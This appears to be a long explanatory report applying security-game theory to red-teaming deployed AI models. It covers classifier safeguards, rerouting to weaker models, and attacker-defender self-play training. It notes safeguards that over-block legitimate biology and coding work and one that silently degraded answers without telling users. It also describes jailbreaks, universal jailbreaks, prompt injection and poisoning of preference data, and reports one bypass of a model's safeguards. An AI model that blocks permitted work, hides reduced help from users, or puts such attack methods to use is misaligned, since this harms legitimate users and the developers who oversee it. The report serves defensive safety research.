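# Game-theoretic models of red-teaming against many different attackers

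## Red-teaming and the basic security game

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it with permission to find its weaknesses. The red team, which may be people, programs or both, tries to make the system do things its developer has ruled out, such as helping with a cyberattack, and reports what worked. The developer repairs what it can and assesses the remaining risk. Once the system is public, other people try the same thing without permission. The defender is whoever runs the system and has to protect it, and an attacker is anyone outside the defender's control who tries to make the system break its rules, whatever the motive.

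Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to plan that protection. Security agencies have used it since 2007 to schedule patrols at airports and harbours. Most of the models behind those schedules have a single attacker who reasons well. A public AI system has many attackers, who differ in their goals, skill and persistence. Researchers don't yet know how much of the older theory still applies in this case.

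### What a red team does

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the system's developers. Its *red team* entry, which comes from ordinary computer security, describes a group authorized to imitate what a potential adversary could do. Practitioners seem to think of their work in the second sense, since those interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described themselves as stand-ins for malicious actors.

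People use the term "red-teaming" more loosely than these definitions suggest. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that red-teaming is only one phase of AI testing, though people apply the word to every kind. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own practice, includes harms that users could encounter without any adversarial intent. Those harms matter, but they fall outside the models because a game needs an opponent.

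A red team is an imperfect substitute for the attackers it imitates because it can be stronger or weaker than they are. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes many of these differences while sketching how a developer might argue that the risk from misuse is low. Its red team is meant to be stronger than the novices it represents. The developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and lets them pursue the easiest harmful requests in any order, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular sequence. But a red team can also be weaker than real attackers, because its members get bored and may not want to delay a release if they work for the developer or own shares in it.

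Red teams and real attackers also differ in access. While preparing the models described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI let outside testers read the safety monitor's reasoning and see in real time how its classifiers labelled each attempt, which no real attacker can do. Real attacks are also often cruder than the ones researchers write about, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes, so a very capable red team may find weaknesses that few attackers would reach.

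A red team's instructions also influence where it looks, whereas attackers have no instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian et al., 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods. Engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and instructions often told human testers what they must not do. The paper also reports an experiment that changed only the instructions, keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. Across 22,500 attacks on five models, the wording helped predict the success rate. Instructions that gave examples of harm were associated with more successful attacks, and instructions that explicitly defined the harm were associated with fewer. The attackers in this experiment were language models, so the size of the effect on people is uncertain.

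### Why the defender has to choose

No defender can test or guard everything. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model's outputs are too open-ended to test exhaustively, so evaluators must divide limited human effort and computing among areas of risk. For example, a medical assistant may fail less often than a coding assistant but do more harm when it fails.

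For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. (A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and a universal jailbreak works for many different requests with little or no change.) Four private organisations tested the safeguards over more than a month. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested them and found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific vulnerabilities the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI had given universal jailbreaks priority over those that unlock a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of steps.

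Later models are harder to break. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the strongest GPT-5.6 model. It also warns that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Protection therefore reduces usefulness as well as taking effort, so even a defender with unlimited staff would not want every safeguard at its strictest setting everywhere.

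### Players, strategies and commitment

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. A pure strategy is one action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. For example, a guard who rolls a die each morning to decide which door to watch is playing a mixed strategy. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other side does. If both sides play best responses to each other, they are in a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution when players choose at the same time.

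Security planners have mostly used a different model, the Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the defender) commits to a strategy before a follower (the attacker) responds. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) states that the leader must be unable to go back on the commitment and that the follower must see it before moving. Committing openly can help the leader, as a small game in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) shows. One player picks a row and the other a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

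| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row a pays the row player more than row b whatever the column player does. If both players choose at the same time, the row player takes a, the column player answers with c, and the row player gets 1. If the row player instead commits openly to b, the column player prefers d, and the row player gets 2. The row player can do better still by committing to play a and b with probability one half each. The column player then expects 0.5 from either column, and if they choose d, the row player expects 2.5.

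The column player is indifferent between c and d, and could just as well pick c, which would leave the row player with 0.5. But the row player can break the tie while giving up very little. Playing b with probability 0.51 makes d strictly better for the column player and still yields 2.49. For this reason theorists usually assume that an indifferent follower does what suits the leader. Without this assumption, the leader could get as close to 2.5 as desired but never reach it, so there would be no best commitment.

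### The standard security game

A security game is a Stackelberg game in which a defender spreads limited protection over targets and an attacker picks one to attack. For each target t, the defender chooses a coverage x_t, which is the probability that the target is protected when the attack comes. With R units of protection, the coverages can add up to at most R.

Coverage summarises a mixed strategy over whole plans. Suppose a defender tosses a coin to choose between two patrols, one protecting targets 1 and 2 and the other protecting targets 2 and 3. Coverage is then 1/2 on target 1, 1 on target 2 and 1/2 on target 3. The attacker may know these probabilities, but does not know which patrol was chosen today.

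Each target carries four payoffs. The defender gets U_d^c(t) if the attacker strikes t while it is covered and U_d^u(t) if it is uncovered; the attacker gets U_a^c(t) and U_a^u(t) in the same two cases. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The payoffs depend only on the target under attack and on whether it has protection, so it makes no difference what was happening at the others. The expected payoffs from an attack on t are then

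U_d(t) = x_t · U_d^c(t) + (1 − x_t) · U_d^u(t)

U_a(t) = x_t · U_a^c(t) + (1 − x_t) · U_a^u(t)

The usual solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In it, the defender chooses the coverage that gives it the highest payoff, given that the attacker will attack the target that is best for the attacker and break ties in the defender's favor. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) calls the defender's payoff in this equilibrium the highest leader payoff. One way to find it is to compute, for each target, the defender's best coverage among those that lead the attacker to choose that target, and then keep the best of the results.

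The attacker only needs to observe the coverage, but the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs, and Korzhyk and colleagues acknowledge that defenders generally do not know these exactly. They also show that in a broad class of security games, where the defender can rearrange protection freely enough, the defender's strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. It is therefore still a sound choice in these games if the attacker does not observe the coverage before attacking. This guarantee can fail when one attacker can hit several targets at once.

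### A two-target example

Suppose a defender has one unit of protection to divide between two targets. Target A is help with cyberattacks, and target B is less serious content that breaks the rules. A successful attack is worth 4 to the attacker on A and 2 on B, and the defender loses the same amount. An attack on a covered target is worth 0 to both. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so the game is zero-sum.

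If the defender covers A with probability x, it covers B with probability 1 − x. The attacker's expected gain is 4(1 − x) from attacking A and 2x from attacking B, since B is unprotected with probability x.

| Coverage of A | Attacker's gain from A | Attacker's gain from B | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

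The defender does best by making both targets equally attractive to the attacker. This requires 4(1 − x) = 2x, which gives x = 2/3 and an expected loss of 4/3. Any other division makes one target worth more than 4/3, and the attacker will choose that one. If the defender always guards A, the more valuable target, an attacker who notices can go to B and take 2 without any risk. Splitting the protection evenly is no better, because the attacker can then expect to gain 2 by attacking A.

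If the attacker can observe the defender's plan, a random plan therefore gives an expected loss of 4/3, compared with 2 for a fixed plan. The attacker may know that A is protected two-thirds of the time but still cannot tell whether it is protected at the moment of the attack. If A's current status leaks, randomizing no longer helps, because the attacker will wait until A is unprotected and take 4.

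The defender gains nothing by committing first in this game. The Nash and Stackelberg solutions are the same in finite two-player zero-sum games, so a defender who moved at the same time as the attacker would also choose 2/3. How the attacker breaks ties doesn't matter either, because the defender loses 4/3 whichever target is attacked.

Setting x, the coverage of A, 0.1 too low raises the expected loss by 0.4, while setting it 0.1 too high raises the loss by 0.2. A defender who is unsure of the right value therefore has some reason to cover A more, at least if the attacker values the two targets as the example assumes.

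### Airports, flights and harbours

The first major deployment was ARMOR, which has scheduled road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007. The police had too few officers and dogs to cover all eight terminals at once, and the terminals differed in size and passenger numbers, so each had its own payoffs. IRIS followed in 2009 and assigns US air marshals to flights. It had far more targets than ARMOR, and because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back, it had to schedule whole tours instead of single flights.

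In April 2011 the US Coast Guard began to use a third system, PROTECT, in the port of Boston. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, by Shieh, An and colleagues, describes the system's opponent as a terrorist who watches the patrols before possibly attacking. Unlike its predecessors, PROTECT allowed for errors in the attacker's choice. A firm of risk analysts set the values of the targets from factors such as economic damage and loss of life. Patrol records from before PROTECT show a regular lull on one day of the week, which an observer could exploit. The lull disappeared after the Coast Guard began to randomise its patrols.

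It is harder to measure how much these systems improved safety. Kim and colleagues credit security games with saving the US government over $100 million, but those savings are little evidence of how many attacks were prevented. In Boston, the Coast Guard used what was in effect a red team. Mock attackers assessed the port from a terrorist's point of view before and after the Coast Guard adopted its system, and judged that deterrence had improved. The Coast Guard had to rely on their judgment because such attacks are too rare to measure deterrence by counting them.

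All three systems were designed for an adversary who might attack a single target once, after careful study. De Nittis and Trovò (2018) point out in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* that poachers, by contrast, attack often, spend little effort on each attempt and seldom study the patrols at length, but leave enough data for a defender to learn how they choose targets.

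## How a security game maps onto a deployed AI system

A defender who plans with a security game has to specify the targets, what protects them, what attackers can see and what each outcome is worth. Most of these are fairly obvious at an airport, but for an AI system they are partly a matter of choice, and some of the choices change the mathematics of the game.

### The parts of the game

| Part of the game | At an airport | In a deployed AI system |
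|---|---|---|
| Target | A terminal | An area of harm, a task, or a tool the system can use |
| Protection | Officers and dogs | Reviewers' hours, red-team effort, classifiers, monitoring, identity checks, bans |
| Coverage | The chance that a patrol is there | The chance that the safeguards stop an attempt |
| Commitment | The odds built into the patrol schedule | Published policies, and refusals that users can see |
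| Observation | Watching the patrols | Sending requests and noting the replies |
| Attacker's payoff | Damage done | Help beyond what other tools provide, less the effort of getting it |
| Defender's payoff | Damage suffered | Harm to the public, and the cost to legitimate users |

The broadest way to define targets is by area of harm. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5 with new safeguards in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Broad targets keep the game small, but they group together requests that differ a lot in danger. For example, people look for flaws in software both to attack it and to defend it, while building a working exploit is more plainly offensive. By September Anthropic had split the cybersecurity target in two. According to Anthropic's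 *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the new version could look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits.

Red-teaming comes before the other protections, but it protects nothing until the developer fixes what the red team found. An identity check happens before a user gets access, a classifier acts during a request, and a ban follows once someone has noticed misuse. The classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and intervenes when they look dangerous, is the closest equivalent of a guard at a door. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to Fable 5, so unlike the police in Los Angeles it never has to leave a door unwatched, but attackers can fool the classifiers.

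Coverage means something slightly different for a classifier than for a patrol. A patrol with a coverage of 2/3 is absent at random a third of the time, while a classifier with the same coverage is always present but misses a third of the attacks. An attacker who finds an input that works can expect it to work again, so for that attacker the coverage has dropped to nearly zero. Defenders can still randomise as a patrol does when they choose which conversations a human will read, because people can't read them all.

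A defender commits by publishing rules and enforcing them where users can see. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, a weaker model usually answers it and the user gets a notice, so attackers can find the boundary by trying different requests. The defender chooses whether to make enforcement visible. At launch Anthropic also had a safeguard against requests for help developing advanced AI models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the model would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry it apologised and made the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", whereas it could target hidden ones more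 narrowly and release them sooner.

This reasoning holds in the two-target example, where a successful attack is worth 4 on target A and 2 on target B. With the best coverage, the defender loses the same amount whatever the attacker knows, so secrecy adds nothing. A defender who covers both targets equally loses 2 to an attacker who knows this, but only 1 if the attacker guesses wrong and attacks B. Secrecy therefore helps a defender whose coverage is badly placed, but only until attackers find the gaps.

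The commitment is also less firm than the theory requires, because Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards several times in its first three months. An attacker who studied them in June learned a strategy that the defender had partly abandoned by August. A realistic model needs a defender who commits for a limited period and then moves again.

Payoffs are harder to set for an AI system than for an airport, where planners could start from passenger numbers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out a draft scale for jailbreak severity, which the company is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Two of its four criteria resemble the attacker's payoff. They measure how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools and how many different offensive tasks it works for. A third measures the skill and the number of retries needed to turn the jailbreak into an attack, which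 would reduce that payoff. The fourth measures how easily people can obtain the technique, which in a game would determine how many attackers can use it. A defender who wanted to calculate coverage from these scores would still have to decide how much more harm a high score represents than a low one.

### Assigning evaluators to domains

Kim and colleagues propose using security games in three areas of AI safety: auditing training data, evaluation and deployment. Their paper is a research agenda published in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of a 2026 conference on multi-agent systems. It contains no experiments or worked solutions to the games it describes.

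The data-auditing game concerns the human judgements that developers use to train models, typically about which of two answers is better. An attacker among the people who supply these judgements can submit false ones, and Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1–5% of such data can meaningfully change a model's outputs. The defender commits in advance to a policy for rechecking some of the data. Kim and colleagues concede that attackers will rarely see the whole policy, but they regard the Stackelberg assumption that attackers do see it as conservative, because a policy that works when part of it leaks is likely to work in milder conditions too.

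This is right for zero-sum games, as long as the leak doesn't reveal which items the defender will actually recheck, but it isn't right for games in general. In the small row-and-column game from Korzhyk and colleagues, committing to row b helps the row player only because the column player sees the commitment. If the column player misses it and plays c, the row player gets 0. Their guarantee for many security games may not apply here, because someone who corrupts many judgements attacks several targets at once.

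In the deployment game, a company with several models of differing ability and cost decides which model handles each task. The attacker looks for tasks that the company has given to its less capable models.

The evaluation game is the closest to red-teaming. Its targets are domains such as coding, medicine and law. Its resources are reviewers, who may be human experts, weaker language models or teams of AI agents, each with different strengths and costs. Solving the game assigns reviewers to domains, and the reviewers then choose how to red-team the model within their assigned domain.

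Kim and colleagues use the adversary in this game to represent either an attacker who exploits lightly monitored areas or uncertainty about where the model fails. These call for different plans because an attacker moves to wherever protection is thin, while mistakes in medical answers don't become more common when reviewers are busy with code. Planning for chance failures as if an opponent chose them is cautious, but it may direct a lot of effort at failures that are very unlikely.

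Reviewers' hours are also different from coverage. A reviewer who tested legal advice in March isn't there when someone attacks in June, so the testing makes the system safer only if it found a flaw and the developer fixed it. To use the formulas for expected payoffs, a defender would need to know how much an extra hour of testing reduces the chance of a successful attack in each domain. The paper notes that this reduction will differ between domains but doesn't estimate it.

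The paper raises several difficulties, and a central one is tail risk, meaning rare failures with very large consequences. Suppose a model fails in 1 coding task in 100, with a loss of 1 each time, and in 1 medical task in 10,000, with a loss of 100. The average loss per task is 0.01 in both domains, so a defender who looks only at averages has no reason to favour either. A defender who fears the large loss will send more reviewers to medicine, but how many more depends on how much worse the defender considers one loss of 100 than a hundred losses of 1. The game doesn't determine this, so the defender has to decide. The medical failure is also hard to find, since a team that runs 3,000 medical tests has about a 74% chance of seeing no failures.

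Composite tasks are another difficulty. An AI agent that reads email, searches files and sends messages may be safe at each step and still leak a secret by combining the steps. A list of separate targets omits that leak, and a list that includes the combinations soon becomes very long. Ten tools, for example, give 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

Finally, the defender has to learn how attackers behave. This is possible for poachers, but Kim and colleagues think it will be hard to do from jailbreak logs and red-team records, because there is so little data. Red-team records also reflect the instructions the testers worked under. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that security games assume a very strong adversary, and suggest working out what a defender can guarantee against weaker, more realistic ones.

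### Actions other than refusing

In the standard game, a guard either protects a target or is absent. The operator of an AI system has more options, and Anthropic used many of them in 2026. In April it released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of organisations that defend software or run critical infrastructure. In June it released the next version in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model, went to the general public, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request that classifiers flagged. Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on both models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests.

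This arrangement has continued, with more levels of access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a programme that gives vetted security teams reduced safeguards on the company's mid-range models and will later give them access to its strongest ones. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two names still refer to one model, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for the less restricted version.

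A defender's options depend on what it knows about its users. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Identity checks let a defender distinguish between users more finely, but attackers can try to defeat the checks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and Anthropic says distillation often involves thousands of fake accounts.

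Kim and colleagues treat the weaker model as a vulnerability that attackers look for, while Anthropic sends requests to a weaker model as a protection. Both views are reasonable, because a weaker model makes more mistakes on a medical question but also gives less help with a cyberattack.

In the two-target example, an attacker gained 0 from a covered target, but rerouting changes that. Suppose an attacker who meets protection on A now reaches a weaker model, whose help is worth 1. If x is again the coverage of A, the expected gain from attacking A becomes 4(1 − x) + x, or 4 − 3x, while the gain from attacking B is still 2x. The two are equal at x = 4/5, and the defender's expected loss rises from 4/3 to 8/5. Rerouting is therefore less secure than refusing in this example, and the defender would choose it only because legitimate users would still get an answer.

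The result is different if anyone can use the weaker model anyway. The attacker then has that 1 without attacking, and keeps it while attacking B, so the gain from B is 2x + 1. The two gains are equal at x = 3/5. The expected loss is 11/5, but 1 of this would occur in any case, so the attack adds only 6/5. Refusing would be no safer than rerouting, because a refused attacker would use the weaker model. The best coverage of A is therefore 3/5 if attackers can get the weaker model elsewhere and 4/5 if they can't, which is a good reason to score a jailbreak by how far it goes beyond existing tools.

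Anthropic applied this test to the report that led to the export controls. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. By its own account, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though US government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were very strong.

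### Assumptions that have to change

The standard game starts from a fixed list of targets with known payoffs, but no one has such a list for a general-purpose model. Kim and colleagues point out that failures can be subtle or delayed, or can appear only when several models interact, and that payoffs may shift quickly. In biology, it is hard even to define where a target begins and ends, because beneficial research can involve pathogens and toxins. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and Anthropic mentions a blood-pressure drug that came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A more realistic game would let the defender discover targets over time and reserve some effort for those it hasn't thought of.

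The budget also works differently in a deployed AI system. A patrol at one terminal is unavailable to the others, so coverages can add up to at most R. A single classifier can cover thousands of kinds of request at once, so raising the coverage of one needn't lower that of another. The skilled work of building the classifier is still scarce. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards.

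Shared protection can also fail for every target at once. Suppose ten harmful tasks each have a coverage of 0.9 and an attacker tries all ten. On average one attempt succeeds, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is one in ten billion. If all ten tasks rely on one classifier, and the only way past it is a universal jailbreak, the chance is one in ten. The defender therefore needs to know how likely the protections are to fail together, as well as the coverage of each target.

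Safeguards can also fail to different degrees, so the game would need several states instead of just two, covered and uncovered. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets only into this margin or slightly past it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour but falls well short of a universal jailbreak.

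An attack on an airport is a single event that takes substantial resources, but a user whose request to an AI system fails can try again. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could restart or rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. The company thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them require enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. A security game for a deployed AI system therefore has to replace the single attack with a sequence of attempts, each of which takes some effort and risks detection.

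A repair to an AI system keeps working after it is made, unlike a patrol, which protects a terminal only while it is there. After the Amazon report, for example, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Because this kind of protection accumulates, the game can't treat it as a resource that is renewed every day. But the 99% figure applies only to that technique, and the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

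That side effect conflicts with the assumption that covering a target always helps the defender. In the standard game, protection has no downside beyond using up the budget, however many innocent people pass the guard. At Fable 5's launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they blocked almost all questions about biology. An update in August cut the biology interventions by about 85%, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session than before. Some of this downside remains. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 60.9%. The defender's payoff therefore has to include a loss that occurs even when no one attacks.

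Some of the legitimate users affected are testers. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker model. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days.

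## Models with a single attacker

Most game-theoretic work on red-teaming language models sets one attacker against one defender, both usually language models. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers it, and a third model, the judge, assesses the answer. Researchers train both players by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. They hope to produce a defender that is hard to attack. A strategy in these games is a way of choosing text, rather than a way of dividing guards among targets.

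### The Red Teaming Game

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Game*, set out what they believed to be the first such game. Their red team can include several models, but these all have the same interests, so they amount to a single attacker. The paper mainly studies a red team of one model. The attacker tries to get toxic output from the defender over a conversation of up to three turns.

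Each side starts with a few strategies. In every iteration, Ma and colleagues computed an equilibrium of the game limited to those strategies, trained a new strategy for each side to do as well as possible against the other side's equilibrium mixture, and added it to that side's collection. They measured progress by exploitability, the total amount the players could gain by switching to best responses, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In their experiment, it fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 in 15 iterations. The best responses also came from training, so the true exploitability would be higher if training missed a better attack.

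### Training both sides together

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system from June 2025 that trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless. It wins if the defender gives a harmful answer to a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Without the harmless requests, the defender could always win by refusing everything.

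The game is zero-sum, with the objective

min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[ r(y_A, y_D) ]

Here π_A is the attacker's way of choosing a prompt y_A, π_D is the defender's way of choosing an answer y_D, and r is the judge's score for the defender, between −1 and 1. In the theory, an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. The solution concept is a Nash equilibrium. In each step of training, the model writes attacks, answers them, and learns from the scores in both roles. In either role, it can reason in private before it writes. Extra rewards encourage the attacker to keep the meaning of the original request.

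AdvGame, from December 2025, trains the attacker and defender as two separate models and drops the zero-sum objective. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a model able to write harmful attacks is bound to be unsafe as a defender, so the two roles need separate models. Under a zero-sum objective, the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

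Each AdvGame player maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. For the defender this is

E[ R − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where x is the attacker's prompt, y is the answer, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the size of the penalty. The judge doesn't give scores; it compares two answers and picks the better one, a task that Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable. They show that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium if each player can set its behaviour separately for every input. The defender's best way of answering a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, and the penalty leaves only one best way. Once the defender's behaviour is fixed, the same reasoning gives the attacker a unique best strategy.

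*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, February 2026) models the exchange as a sequential game in which the attacker moves first and the defender sees the prompt before answering. Wen, He and colleagues look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to play a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They train separate attacker and defender models in turns, freezing one while the other learns. The payoffs are opposed, apart from a small reward for writing attacks in the right format. Before the game begins, they train the attacker on worked examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, because an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks.

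All three papers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the same set of disguised harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate, here the percentage of those requests that got a harmful answer.

| Tests by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | The paper's own later system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 41.1% | AdvGame, 8.5% |
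| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% | 44.2% | MAGIC, 19.8% |

The original model is the same in every row, but its score varies by 17 points. The papers used different judges, so the last column doesn't establish that AdvGame is safer than MAGIC. Within each row, though, training made a large difference.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from an adapting attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained a larger model on a fixed set of attacks, attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, against 37.2% with an adapting attacker. When Paulus and colleagues stopped their attacker from improving, the success rate rose from 8.5% to 16.6%, but keeping the adapting attacker and having the judge score answers one at a time raised it more, to 30.8%. In MAGIC, freezing the attacker lowered the success rate from 19.8% to 12.7%, but the defender also answered fewer harmless requests, 81.2% instead of 94.5%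 on one test. An adapting attacker therefore seems to help, though in MAGIC it made the defender more useful rather than safer.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used the same idea on a much larger scale, training an attacker called GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red mostly practises prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email.

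Each round of training begins with a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. The attacker may change only a limited piece of outside content, and an attack that breaks the rules earns nothing. The attacker can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, after which the defender continues its task. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the task. If the defender resists but fails the task, both may earn nothing, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum. Wallace and colleagues don't define an equilibrium for it.

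GPT-Red is a single attacker trained against a population of defenders. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders forced it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. Liu and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, with 86.3% of its attacks using a single tactic. When the defender adapted, no tactic made up more than 30%.

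OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In an exercise based on public competition scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks people had written for the competition, though those attacks were older than the model and their authors had no chance to adapt them. On a harder set of attacks and tasks, also kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

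### A safe answer to every prompt

Liu and colleagues prove that if their game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. Suppose instead that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt, which scores −1. The attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's score at −1. Since the attacker is already playing a best response, the defender's equilibrium score can't be higher than −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing every prompt, since refusing is always safe. The defender would therefore gain by switching, which is impossible at a Nash equilibrium.

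The argument assumes that a refusal scores at least 0 and that the attacker wants the lowest possible score. When the defender's answers are random, as a language model's usually are, the argument holds only for the average score. Suppose there are two prompts. The best answer to the first is a refusal, which scores 0, while the second has an excellent answer that scores 1. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the defender refuses it. If the attacker sent the second, the defender would choose with equal probability between the excellent answer and an unsafe one that scores −1, for an average of 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the attacker can't lower the average score by switching prompts and the defender gains nothing by changing its answer to a prompt it never receives. Yet half the answers to the second prompt would be unsafe.

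Subgame perfection rules this out, because the defender must respond as well as it can to the second prompt too. Wen and colleagues show that every answer is then safe. If the defender sometimes gave an answer that scored below the best available one, it could raise its average score by giving the best answer instead. So all its answers must have the best available score, which is at least the score of a refusal and therefore at least 0.

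This second proof doesn't use what the attacker wants, so a defender at a subgame perfect equilibrium would be safe against any attacker, and therefore against any population of attackers. But the equilibrium condition already requires the defender to give a top-scoring answer to every possible prompt, which is very close to the conclusion, so the theorem gives little help in building such a defender.

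### Why training can stop short of equilibrium

Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own result, and Wen and colleagues call the exact equilibrium generally intractable for large language models. There are far too many possible prompts for the defender to practise on each one, so the researchers hope its improvement on the training prompts carries over to the rest.

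Training can also cycle if each side keeps switching to its best response to the other's last move. In the two-target example, where a successful attack is worth 4 on A and 2 on B, the defender guards A, so the attacker switches to B and gains 2. The defender then moves to B, so the attacker returns to A and gains 4. The defender's loss after the attacker's moves averages 3 and never settles at the equilibrium value of 4/3. Real training moves in smaller steps, and Wallace and colleagues found little sign of cycling. Later versions of their attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender.

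The training objective can also differ from the one in the theorem. With AdvGame's penalty, the defender's best strategy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(R/β), so every answer the starting model might have given keeps some probability. Even an exact equilibrium of AdvGame would therefore allow an occasional unsafe answer. Self-RedTeam's training includes a similar but smaller penalty, along with the rewards for format and meaning. Liu and colleagues interpret these rewards as limits on what each player may do, which preserves the theorem only if the limits are strict enough.

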